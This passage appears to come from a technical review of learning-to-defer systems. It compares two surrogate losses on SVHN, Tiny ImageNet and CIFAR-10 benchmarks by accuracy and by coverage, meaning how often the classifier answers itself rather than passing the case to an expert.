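| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.78 ± 0.06% | 96.08 ± 0.11% | 78.9% | 27.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.89 ± 0.49% | 51.13 ± 0.56% | 45.6% | 21.7% |

The new loss is more accurate in every comparison, but by less than half a point. The losses differ far more in coverage, the share of images the classifier answers itself. On SVHN, coverage was 79% with the older loss, $L_{CE}$, and only 27% with the new one, for almost the same accuracy. The classifier and an expert are probably both right on many of these images, so accuracy alone is not enough to determine who should answer. If the experts were radiologists, the older loss would save most of their time and lower accuracy by 0.3 points.

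A 2026 preprint by Montreuil and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the same two losses. On CIFAR-10 with redundant simulated experts, the system trained with the loss of Mao and colleagues stayed at 70.3% accuracy, and its classifier was right only 10.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The system had apparently learned to defer everything. The design of the experts is a likely reason. In the 2025 test, no expert could help on 40% of the classes, so the classifier had to learn them. In the 2026 test, the experts were fairly reliable throughout, so a system trained with a loss that has weak gradients on confident mistakes could end up always deferring.

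The $L_{CE}$ version did better than that, though it still lowered the classifier's accuracy somewhat. With 16 redundant experts, its classifier reached 89.5%, against 91.1% for a classifier trained without experts. On CIFAR-10H with ten real annotators, its classifier reached 88.8%, against 89.2% for one trained with the separate outputs of Montreuil and colleagues. These differences are small compared with the failure of the same loss on the simulated data with 24 experts, which Montreuil and colleagues had designed to expose its weakness.
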